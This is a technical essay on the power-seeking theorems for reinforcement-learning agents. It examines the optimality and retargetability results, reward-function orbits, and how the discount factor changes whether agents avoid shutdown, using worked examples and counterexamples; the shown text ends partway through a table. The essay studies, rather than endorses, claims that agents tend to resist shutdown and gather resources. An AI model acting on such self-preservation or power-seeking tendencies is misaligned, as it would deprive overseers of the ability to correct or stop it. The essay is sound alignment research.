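# Power-seeking theorems beyond optimal agents and random rewards: the role of the discount factor

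## The original theorems on optimal agents

Power-seeking theorems concern which actions suit the largest number of possible goals. They grew out of an informal argument, known as instrumental convergence, that Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed. It holds that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of this argument into theorems about idealized agents that always follow a best available plan. Under certain conditions on the environment, more goals are best served by keeping options open than by closing them off, and shutdown closes off nearly all options.

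How much such an agent cares about the distant future matters a great deal. The theorem that most directly covers shutdown applies only to an agent that gives no weight to temporary rewards.

### Decision processes and discounting

The theorems use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. This model, called a Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that determines the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as reward at each step it spends there.

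The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one; at γ = 0.99, it counts about nine tenths as much. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any state. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which is a state the agent cannot leave.

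Turner and colleagues separate the environment from the goal by means of the discounted visit distribution. Fix a policy and a starting state. For each state, add up γ^t over all the time steps t at which the agent is there (weighted by probability, if chance plays a part). This gives a vector with one entry per state, and the entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is then a weighted sum:

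value = sum over all states s of (discounted visits to s) × (reward at s)

At γ = 0.9, an agent sitting in a terminal state has 10 discounted visits there and none anywhere else. An agent that alternates between two states has about 5.26 visits to the one it starts in and 4.74 to the other. The environment determines which vectors are available, and the best one depends on the reward function. "More options" can then be defined exactly as a larger set of available vectors.

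*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets up the problem differently, using finite decision trees with an arbitrary utility for each final outcome, so it has no discount factor. In the Markov setting, the agent collects rewards along an endless path, so the setup must specify how to weigh early rewards against later ones.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

The main example in Turner and colleagues has eight states. From a start state the agent can enter a terminal shutdown state, a left room or a right room, and it can never come back. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right room the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower state indefinitely. In the left room it can stay in the lower state, but it has to leave the upper one after a single step.

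Intuitively, the right room offers everything the left room does and a bit more. Formally, the set of visit distributions available through the right room contains a copy of the set available through the left. If we swap each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right (entrance with entrance, upper with upper, lower with lower), every visit distribution available through the left room becomes one available through the right room. In general, a set B of visit distributions contains a copy of a set A if some such swapping of states turns A into a subset of B.

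An orbit does for goals what a copy does for plans. Take a reward function and permute which state gets which reward, in every possible way. The resulting collection is the orbit of that reward function. Eight different rewards on eight states give an orbit of 40,320 members. Within an orbit the theorems compare two head counts:

(members for which B is optimal and A is not) ≥ (members for which A is optimal and B is not)

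When this holds in every orbit, Turner and colleagues write that B is optimal at least as often as A for "most" reward functions. Orbit members that make both options optimal, or neither, do not affect the comparison. The formal definition uses probability distributions over reward functions, and a single known reward function is the simplest special case.

Swapping rewards proves the inequality. Suppose some reward function makes left better than right, and the best plan through the left room is worth v. If we swap the rewards of the paired states, the right-hand counterpart of that plan becomes worth v. Every left-hand plan is now worth what its right-hand counterpart was worth before the swap, which was less than v. So the swapped reward function makes right better than left. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favour right as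 favour left.

An orbit can be split evenly between the two rooms. If one state has reward 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has eight members, of which three favour the left room, three favour the right, and two, which reward the start state or the shutdown state, favour neither. Other orbits favour the right room. Suppose γ is 0.9, the upper state of the left room has reward 1, the lower state of the right room has 0.8, and the rewards are 0 elsewhere. The agent can occupy the left room's upper state only every other step, so going left is worth roughly 0.53 per step and going right is worth 0.8. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent still does better going right, because it can stay in the state with reward 1 indefinitely. Right is strictly ahead in that orbit. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the larger set contains an extra plan that is the unique best plan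 for some goal, then the reverse inequality fails.

The word "most" is misleading to readers who expect a probability. The inequality gives each permutation of a reward function the same weight, but this does not mean that a permuted goal is as likely as the original. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same fact to make a sharper objection. He imagines an agent in the eight-state example that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else. Most permutations of those numbers favour one of the rooms, but the agent maximizes the numbers it has, so it shuts down. Counting permutations does not show whether such agents are rare.

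The count becomes a probability when the rewards of the different states are drawn independently from the same distribution. Every permutation of a reward function is then as likely as the original, so the option with the higher count is at least as likely to be optimal as the other.

### Two theorems with different prices

Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result about what is optimal, and discussions of AI risk often run them together.

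Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at a state. Suppose that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and that the agent has no other way into either branch. Then a is optimal at least as often as a′ in every orbit, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. The second condition ensures that swapping the two branches leaves the agent's other options unchanged. The choice between the left and right rooms meets both conditions, so the result covers short-sighted agents as well as farsighted ones.

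The proposition requires an exact symmetry. A visit distribution depends on when the agent reaches each state as well as which states it reaches, because each visit is weighted by a power of γ set by its time step. The larger branch must therefore contain a copy of the smaller one that matches it step for step. Adding one extra corridor before the right room destroys the copy of the left room, even though the corridor removes none of the right room's options. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

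Theorem 6.13 requires much less because it considers only the agent's long-run behavior. Multiplying a visit distribution by (1 − γ) and letting γ rise to 1 removes the contribution of any finite stretch of time, leaving the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution. It alone determines average reward, meaning reward per step over an endless future. Suppose two sets of these distributions are reachable from the same state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the other distributions worth considering involve none of the same states, then in every orbit the larger set contains an average-optimal distribution at least as often as the smaller. The corridors the agent passes through, and their order, no longer matter.

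Corollary 6.14 applies this to shutdown. The smaller set is a single state in which the agent can remain forever, and the larger set contains every other long-run destination. One other such state is enough to provide the copy, and a second makes the tendency strict. Average-optimal agents therefore tend not to end up in any given state of this kind. This is a weak conclusion for most such states, since a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still cross it or idle there for an hour. But a terminal state, such as shutdown, has no exit, so an agent must avoid it completely to end up anywhere else.

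Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but discarding its score. Moving into an adjacent ghost leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, it is average-optimal not to walk into the ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the real score.

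So the shutdown result is about average reward. To keep the mathematics light, Thorstad sets the corollary aside and presents the result as following from the first kind of theorem at every discount factor. But the eight-state example does not meet the proposition's condition. The agent reaches shutdown in one step but must pass through an entrance before it can settle in a room, so no relabelling matches the two paths. The simplification hides the assumption about the agent's horizon, which is the source of much of the difficulty.

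Average reward is an extreme case, and Turner and colleagues did not prove that the same tendency holds for optimal policies when γ is close to 1. They left that link to future work, and Turner repeats that statement in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The claims about resources have even less support. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In the thesis, Turner adds the informal reason that an agent with a million dollars and two years should be able to reach many more final states than an agent with a thousand dollars and two months. This argument is plausible, but it is a sketch, and neither work proves the conjecture.

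The result that does carry over to γ near 1 concerns a separate quantity, POWER. The POWER of a state is the best return the agent could obtain from the next step onward, averaged over some distribution of reward functions and multiplied by (1 − γ) to keep it on the scale of a single reward. A move towards higher POWER can be less likely to be optimal than the alternative. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, the move towards higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the alternative.

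POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. For a given goal, however, a tiny change in γ can change which plan is optimal.

### The fork example

A smaller environment shows how the discount factor affects an optimal agent. At the start, the agent can move either to a permanent shutdown state or to a transit state. It spends one step in the transit state and can then move to any one of k permanent final states. The calculation below follows directly from the definitions.

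Both moves share the reward of the start state, so it drops out. Rescaling what is left puts each option on the scale of a single reward:

shutdown: R(shutdown)

survival: (1 − γ) × R(transit) + γ × (highest reward among the k final states)

The value of surviving is a mixture of the transit state's reward and the highest reward among the k final states. A short-sighted agent gives most of the weight to the transit state, and a farsighted one gives most of it to the best final state.

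Now let every reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. For a uniform draw, the probability of falling below a number x in that range is x itself. The probability that shutdown is worse than survival is therefore just the average worth of survival. The transit reward averages 1/2, and the highest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1). Hence

probability that surviving is optimal = (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1)

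With k = 9 this gives 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.7 at γ = 0.5, 0.86 at γ = 0.9, and 0.9 at γ = 1. Other values of k show how foresight and options work together:

| Final states (k) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.941 | 0.99 |

With only one final state, raising the discount factor γ doesn't change the probability that survival is optimal, because survival then offers no more choice than shutdown. With γ = 0, adding final states doesn't change it either. For γ between 0 and 1, the probability cannot exceed (1 + γ)/2 however large k becomes, so at γ = 0.5 the limit is 0.75. Heavier discounting lowers the limit because the agent puts more weight on the transit state, and more final states cannot fully offset a low reward there.

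The last column does not depend on the uniform distribution. At γ = 1 only the shutdown state and the k final states matter, and if their rewards are all different, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of these k + 1 states. Across the orbit, k permutations therefore favour survival for every one that favours shutdown. With nine final states the ratio is nine to one, well above the bare majority that the original inequality guarantees. The middle columns do depend on the uniform distribution, because the step from "average worth" to "probability" is valid only for that distribution.

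The fork also shows why the link to γ near 1 needed more work. Suppose shutdown has reward 0.50, the transit state 0, and the best final state 0.51. An average-reward agent survives, but a discounting agent survives only if γ is above about 0.980. If the best final state's reward is 0.501 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.998. For any one reward function without a tie for the highest reward, a sufficiently high γ leads to the same choice as average reward, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for all such functions. Under uniform rewards, close calls are rare enough that the k = 9 figure falls short of 0.9 by only 0.4 × (1 − γ). They need not be rare in an arbitrary orbit, and Proposition 6.9 does not cover this case because, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, the fork contains no copy of the shutdown option on the surviving side.

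An agent with a low discount factor may still avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, some other reward function makes exactly the same policies optimal at the second factor as the original did at the first. In the fork, let the transit state be worth 0, shutdown 0.5 and the best final state 1. The agent survives at γ = 0.9 and shuts down at γ = 0.1. Their construction changes the three rewards to 8, 4.5 and 9, and the agent then survives at γ = 0.1 too. The new function in effect rewards the agent early for what lies ahead. Because the new rewards are not a permutation of the old ones, the construction does not preserve the counts within an orbit. Changing γ therefore doesn't affect which behaviours some reward function could make optimal, but it can considerably change how many reward functions in an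 orbit make each behaviour optimal.

These theorems apply to an agent that finds an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expected their main conclusions to generalize, and Turner's thesis replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which requires only that permuting the agent's goal can redirect its choices.

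The other restriction is that the theorems count over orbits, and an orbit contains every rearrangement of the rewards, including ones that no designer would write down and no training process would produce. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how an agent acquires its goals, which the theorems do not model.

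## Retargetability, the condition that replaces optimality

The proof that most reward functions favour the right-hand room used only one fact about how the agent decides, namely that swapping rewards could turn a choice of left into a choice of right. Optimal agents have this property, but so do many agents that choose badly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore assumes this property instead of optimality. It calls a decision rule retargetable from A to B if permuting some parameter of the rule, usually the reward or utility function, turns a choice of A into a choice of B.

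### Pac-Man with three endings

Their running example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, he meets an adjacent ghost and dies immediately. Going right lets him finish at a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the cherry and the apple.

The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and these six assignments form one orbit. The table shows what a utility-maximizing agent and a utility-minimizing agent choose under each assignment.

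| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's choice | Minimizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | death |

The maximizer dies in two rows and survives in four, and swapping utilities shows why. In the top row, death, the cherry and the apple have utilities 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and the maximizer goes for the cherry. Swapping those of death and the apple gives 0, 5, 10, and it goes for the apple. The same two swaps turn the other fatal row, 10, 0, 5, into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. All four results are different, so each row in which the maximizer dies has its own two in which it survives.

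The minimizer also dies in two rows and survives in four, though it dies in different rows. The same exchanges turn the fatal row 0, 10, 5 into the surviving rows 10, 0, 5 and 5, 10, 0, and the fatal row 0, 5, 10 into 5, 0, 10 and 10, 5, 0. More generally, minimizing a utility function u is the same as maximizing −u, so the maximizer's count applies to the orbit of −u. Both agents tend to survive because there are two fruits and only one death, and because an agent that chooses death switches to a fruit when the utilities of those two outcomes are swapped.

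### The definitions

In the general theory, the parameter can be a utility function, a setting on a dial, or anything else that permutations can rearrange. θ denotes one value of the parameter, and Θ denotes the set of values under consideration. The orbit of θ is, as before, the set of its permuted versions (Definition 3.1), but only those in Θ count. In most applications, f(A | θ) is the probability that an agent with parameter θ chooses something in A, and likewise for B, but the theory allows f to be any real number.

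Definition 3.2 makes "most" quantitative. B has an n-to-1 tendency over A if, in every orbit,

(number of members with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of members with f(A | θ) > f(B | θ))

Setting n = 1 gives back the bare majority of the original theorems. The Pac-Man orbit above satisfies the inequality with n = 2.

A rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B (Definition 3.3) if a single permutation φ reverses every choice of A. In symbols, for every θ in Θ,

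if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ)

Here φ·θ means θ permuted by φ, and Θ must contain every permutation of each of its members. Simple retargetability gives a 1-to-1 tendency (Proposition 3.4).

A rule is *multiply retargetable*, with multiplicity n, if each orbit has n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions (Definition 3.5). The conditions must hold for every θ_A in the orbit that favours A, meaning f(A | θ_A) > f(B | θ_A).

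1. Every permutation reverses the choice: f(B | φᵢ·θ_A) > f(A | φᵢ·θ_A) for each i from 1 to n.
2. Every permuted parameter is an allowed one: φᵢ·θ_A is in Θ for each i.
3. Different permutations never give the same result: φᵢ·θ_A ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j, where θ′ is any member of the orbit that favours A, including θ_A itself.

Within an orbit, the same n permutations must work for every member that favours A, but different orbits may use different permutations.

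Condition 2 lets the definition apply to a restricted set of goals, and a restriction can remove or reverse the tendency. Suppose Pac-Man's designers only use utility functions that give the apple 0. Two of the six assignments remain, 10, 5, 0 and 5, 10, 0. Exchanging death and the cherry is still allowed, but exchanging death and the apple leads outside Θ, and the maximizer's two-to-one tendency to stay alive becomes an even split. If the designers always give death 0, the maximizer never dies, and if they always give it 10, the maximizer always dies.

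### Why n permutations give n to 1

Turner and colleagues had left open whether several retargeting permutations guarantee a numerical bound. Theorem 3.6 settles this with a counting argument, which shows that if a rule is multiply retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n, then B has an n-to-1 tendency over A.

Fix an orbit. Let O_A be the members that favour A and O_B the members that favour B.

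If we apply φ₁ to every member of O_A, the results are all in Θ by condition 2. They are also in the same orbit, because composing two permutations gives another permutation. By condition 1 they all favour B, so φ₁ maps O_A into O_B.

The permutation φ₁ is invertible, so it maps distinct members of O_A to distinct members of O_B. The image of O_A under φ₁ therefore has as many members as O_A. The same holds for φ₂ through φₙ, so O_B contains n images, each the size of O_A.

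Condition 3 implies that no two of these images overlap, so O_B contains at least n × |O_A| members, where |O_A| is the size of O_A. The orbit was arbitrary, so this bound holds for every orbit.

The third condition is easy to overlook, but without it safe parameters may not outnumber fatal ones, even if every fatal parameter can be turned into a safe one in n ways. Turner and Tadepalli give an artificial counterexample in which death, the cherry and the apple are assigned the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The rule favours death for the assignments (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival for the other three. Exchanging death's number with either the cherry's or the apple's turns any fatal assignment into a safe one. But these six exchanges produce only three safe assignments, because different fatal assignments can become the same safe one. For example, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3)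 can both be turned into (3, 1, 2).

### Rules that pass and a rule that fails

An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings uniformly at random survives with probability 2/3, whatever its utility function. No parameter makes death more likely than survival, so the three conditions have nothing to apply to and hold trivially for every n. A rule that always picks the cherry meets the definition for the same reason. In ordinary English neither rule is retargetable, since changing the parameter changes nothing. The formal term covers both rules that can be redirected from A to B and rules that never favour A.

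In another of their examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The agent dies at 1 and survives at any other number. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns the fatal setting into one where the agent survives, and the five results are distinct. The rule is therefore retargetable with multiplicity 5, even though B still contains only two outcomes. The 5 reflects how the designers labelled the settings. If they relabelled them so that the agent survived only at 1, the tendency would become five to one in favour of dying. A tendency across parameters is informative about an agent's goals only when the parameter represents goals in some natural way.

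The rule that always chooses death, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", fails condition 1 because every parameter favours A and no permutation changes that. The theorem therefore requires an agent to be sensitive to the parameter, at least when it would otherwise choose the smaller set.

### Rules that look only at expected utility

Checking the three conditions for each decision rule separately would be slow. Theorem A.13 covers a large class of rules at once.

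The agent now chooses among outcome lotteries, which are vectors that record the consequences of a plan. A lottery might give the probability of each ending or, in a Markov decision process, the discounted time spent in each state. Its expected utility is the sum of its entries, each weighted by the utility of its outcome. Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from, with subsets A and B.

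A rule is *EU-determined* if its probability of choosing a lottery from a set X depends only on how many lotteries X and C contain and on the expected utilities of those lotteries, not on which outcomes produced those utilities. Examples include maximizing expected utility, minimizing it, Boltzmann choice (better lotteries are more likely to be chosen), satisficing (a random pick among lotteries above a threshold), and quantilizing (a random pick from the best fraction of the lotteries).

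The theorem also requires n copies of A inside B, given by n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ. Each φᵢ swaps some pairs of outcomes and leaves the rest alone. It turns A into a set Bᵢ inside B and leaves every other copy Bⱼ unchanged. Each φᵢ must also leave the whole option set unchanged (φᵢ·C = C). Under these conditions, any EU-determined rule for choosing from C has an n-to-1 tendency towards B over A.

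The proof needs one identity. Permuting the outcomes and the utilities together changes no expected utility. Since C also stays the same, writing p for the choice probability gives

p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u) = p(X | u)

for any set X inside C. Suppose that u favours A. Then

p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u)

The permuted function therefore gives Bᵢ a higher probability than A, and since B contains Bᵢ, it favours B, which satisfies condition 1. Condition 2 holds because every utility function is allowed. For condition 3, φᵢ leaves Bⱼ unchanged, so p(Bⱼ | φᵢ·u) = p(Bⱼ | u) < p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u). Bᵢ is therefore more probable than Bⱼ under φᵢ·u. By the same argument, if u′ also favours A, then Bⱼ is more probable than Bᵢ under φⱼ·u′. So φᵢ·u and φⱼ·u′ can't be the same function.

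The requirement on C sounds like a technicality, but the result can fail badly without it. Give Pac-Man three options: a coin flip between death and the apple (call it A), a coin flip between the cherry and the apple (B), and the cherry for certain. Exchanging death and the cherry turns A into B, so B contains a copy of A. The exchange also turns "the cherry for certain" into "death for certain", which is not on offer. With utilities 10, 4 and 0, a maximizer does the following:

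| Death | Cherry | Apple | Value of A | Value of B | Value of certain cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | certain cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | certain cherry |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | B |

A is best in three cases and B in one. The certain cherry is best in two of the cases where B would otherwise beat A, and no option displaces A in the same way. An unrelated option can therefore reverse the count between two mirror-image options.

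The number of copies sets n, and a larger set of options need not contain more copies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example with three outcomes. One path leads to a single lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the pair contains one copy. The second lottery in the pair is not a copy, because no permutation of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 produces it. An agent takes the single lottery whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and one of the pair whenever it prefers the second to the first, so equally many permutations of a utility function favor each path.

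Theorem A.13 therefore relaxes the assumptions about how the agent chooses, so it can apply to agents that are random, mediocre or perverse. Its assumptions about the environment are almost as strict as before, and it still requires the options to match exactly.

### Ties and strength of preference

Turner and Tadepalli prove in Lemma B.3 that at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours B *or is indifferent*. With n = 2, this does not imply that two thirds of utility functions make the agent survive, because the two thirds can include indifferent ones. Definition 3.2 compares only the members with a strict preference. If b members favour B, a members favour A and t are tied, the definition requires b ≥ na. So (b + t)/(a + b + t) is at least n/(n + 1), but b/(a + b + t) can be much smaller.

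Pac-Man with utilities 10, 10 and 0 shows the difference. This orbit has only three members, since swapping the two 10s changes nothing. In two of them death ties with one of the fruits for the best outcome, and in the third both fruits beat death. The 2-to-1 inequality holds because the maximizer never strictly prefers death, even though it strictly prefers survival in only one of the three. Even an agent that flips a fair coin between dying and surviving, whatever its utility function, satisfies the inequality for every n.

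The count also omits the size of each preference. Suppose an agent dies with probability 0.99 when death has the highest utility and with probability 0.49 otherwise. In the orbit of 10, 5 and 0, death is more likely than survival under two assignments and less likely under the other four, and the rule is retargetable with multiplicity 2. Averaged over all six assignments, however, the agent dies with probability (2 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.49)/6, or about 0.66.

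EU-determined rules can't behave like that when the copies of A do not overlap and the agent always picks exactly one option. By the identity used in the proof, the copy Bᵢ has the same probability under φᵢ·u as A has under u, so each copy has the same average probability as A over a whole orbit. B contains n separate copies, so its average probability is at least n times that of A, and A's average is at most 1/(n + 1). For these rules, the hypotheses of Theorem A.13 therefore imply a bound on the average probability of choosing A as well as on the count.

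Both results still describe an orbit of utility functions, whereas an actual agent has only one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point about the 2022 theorem, where "tends to" ranges over orbits of objectives and is not a fact about any fixed agent. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations also applies here, and he illustrates it with his own case. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he finds it implausible that he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of permutations that favour crime, but it would hardly change the chance that he commits a crime.

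This is a strong reason not to read n as odds. The theorem is unaffected, because it contains no claim about which members of an orbit are likely.

### Retargeting actions and retargeting outcomes

A and B can be sets of final outcomes or sets of immediate actions. The theorem applies to both, and the two versions can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose an agent faces five buttons. Four kill it immediately, and the fifth opens a door to nine rooms, any one of which it can settle in. If the rewards are assigned to the buttons, the agent presses the button with the highest reward. When the five rewards are all different, that button is fatal in four fifths of the orbit, so the agent tends to die. Now suppose the rewards are assigned to the ten places where the agent can end up, which are death and the nine rooms. When those ten rewards are all different, the best place is a room in nine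 tenths of the orbit. The agent can reach the rooms only by pressing the safe button, so it tends to survive.

Turner and Tadepalli draw the same contrast using the opening position of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where they suppose that all moves but one are fatal. A rule that is retargetable over moves tends to pick a fatal one, while most reward functions over later consequences favour the move that keeps the agent alive.

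Only retargeting over outcomes resembles power-seeking. There, agents that want nine different rooms all press the same button because it is the only way to reach any of them, which is the pattern the instrumental convergence argument describes. When the rewards are on buttons, the agent presses a button for its own sake, regardless of what lies behind it. Adding twenty more fatal buttons would make death even more common without changing what the agent can achieve. Turner and Tadepalli therefore list retargetability over actions among the cases where their results are less concerning, and add that such agents are also less useful in practice.

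Random choice also depends on whether the agent chooses among actions or outcomes. An agent that presses a random button survives one time in five, while an agent that picks one of the ten end points at random and goes there survives nine times in ten. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Choosing among outcomes assumes that the agent knows how to reach them, so even the "random" rule in the Pac-Man example assumes an agent that can reach the cherry or the apple once it has picked one.

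Counting outcomes also has a weakness, because the count depends on what is treated as a separate outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains copies of everything the rest of the environment offers, and the theorems then imply that agents tend to enter it. Thorstad sees two possible replies. Defenders of the theorems can accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, which makes the number of states weak evidence about whether agents avoid shutdown.

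The more natural reply is that the agent would value the dream states alike, which restricts Θ to utility functions that give every dream state the same value. Swapping the utilities of one room and one dream state then leads outside Θ, so condition 2 of Definition 3.5 fails. If the rooms all have different values, no permitted rearrangement changes the value of Dreamland. For a maximizer choosing where to end up, Dreamland then beats the best room for every member of an orbit or for none. An n-to-1 tendency over outcomes therefore depends on the agent's possible goals including ones that assign those outcomes different values.

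## What discounting does to the generalized theorem

The Pac-Man example with three endings has no discount factor. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the 2021 paper called an agent that maximizes the utility of its final state average-optimal, so the example implicitly assumes γ = 1. In the game, the ghost is right next to Pac-Man and the fruit is some distance away. An agent that discounts would care about what happens on the way to the fruit.

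Theorem A.13 doesn't mention γ either. In a decision process, γ enters through the outcome lotteries, which are discounted visit distributions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists as a limitation of the power-seeking theorems their assumption that the agent maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards. The generalized theorem drops the requirement that the agent maximize, but in a decision process the discounted sum remains. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results "apply straightforwardly to MDPs" (Markov decision processes). In their illustration, agents use average reward to choose which cycle of states to end up in. For γ below 1, the theorem still needs copies, which most environments don't have.

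### No copies in the fork

In the fork example, the agent either enters shutdown or passes through one transit state to one of k final states. Write e(s) for the vector with 1 in the entry for state s and 0 everywhere else. With the shared start state left out and the rest rescaled as before, the lotteries are:

shutdown: e(shutdown)

survival in final state i: (1 − γ) e(transit) + γ e(final i)

A permutation reorders a vector's entries without changing their values. The shutdown vector has a single nonzero entry, 1. At γ = 0.9 each survival vector has two, 0.1 and 0.9, so no permutation turns the shutdown vector into a survival vector. The same is true for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the transit entry is 0 and the survival vectors become e(final 1), …, e(final k). Swapping shutdown with any final state then turns the shutdown vector into one of these. This gives k copies of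 the shutdown vector, so the theorem guarantees a k-to-1 tendency to survive.

When γ < 1, exchanging shutdown with final state i turns "shut down now" into "be in final state i now", which the agent cannot do in this environment. The available vectors are the same however well the agent chooses, so replacing a perfect maximizer with a satisficer cannot restore the missing copies.

A theorem whose conditions fail may still have a true conclusion. Here the conclusion fails too.

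### One bad state

Put m transit states in a row before the k final states, with k at least 2. Give every state reward 1 except for one, which gets 0. The orbit has one member for each place the 0 can go. For an optimal agent:

| State with reward 0 | Orbit members | Better option, 0 < γ < 1 | Better option, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | tie | tie |
| Shutdown | 1 | survival | survival |
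| A transit state | m | shutdown | tie |
| A final state | k | tie | tie |

A bad final state doesn't lower the value of surviving, because the agent can pick another one, but an agent that survives can't avoid a bad transit state. If the bad state is the j-th in the row, surviving is worth 1 − (1 − γ)γ^(j−1), which is less than the 1 that shutdown is worth. So m permutations favour shutdown and one favours survival, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 and however large k is. With ten transit states and a thousand final states, ten permutations favour shutdown and one favours survival even at γ = 0.999999, where a bad transit state lowers the return by only about a millionth. Such a small loss would hardly affect an agent that chooses with some randomness, but an optimal agent still chooses shutdown to avoid it.

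Under average reward, these small losses become ties, which the definition of an orbit-level tendency excludes. So at γ = 1 the m permutations no longer count, and only the one that favours survival is counted, which satisfies the k-to-1 inequality.

The reversal can also happen without ties. This matters because this orbit consists almost entirely of ties (1,001 of its 1,012 members in the example with a thousand final states), and one could object that nobody's goals look like that. Suppose there are five transit states and two final states, which makes nine states in all, and their rewards are 0, 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and so on up to 1.007. All nine rewards are different, so the orbit has 362,880 members.

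At γ = 0.99, a transit state with reward 0 lowers the return by at least 0.0096. The other rewards differ by at most 0.007, so no final state can make up the loss. Shutdown is therefore better whenever the 0 falls on a transit state, which happens in 201,600 members, or 56 percent of the orbit. At γ = 0.9999, the same state lowers the return by about 0.0001, which is less than the smallest gap between two rewards. So the choice depends only on whether shutdown or the better final state has the higher reward, and survival is better in 241,920 members, exactly two thirds.

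For any γ below 1, most orderings again favor shutdown if the eight nonzero rewards are close enough together. The same holds for other numbers of final states as long as m is greater than k + 2, because a 0 then falls on a transit state more often than on all the other states combined.

The 2021 paper's eight-state example with left and right rooms shows a milder version of the problem. Besides shutdown, it has three states in which the agent can remain forever. Turner and Tadepalli therefore prove in Corollary D.12 that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, a 3-to-1 tendency. They state this bound, and the more general Theorem D.11 from which it follows, only for average reward.

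To see what happens below γ = 1, give four of the eight states reward 1 and the other four reward 0, and let each entrance lead directly to both inner states of its room. The 70 possible arrangements divide as follows:

| | Favour survival | Favour shutdown | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 35 | 4 | 31 |
| 0 < γ < 1 | 35 | 21 | 14 |

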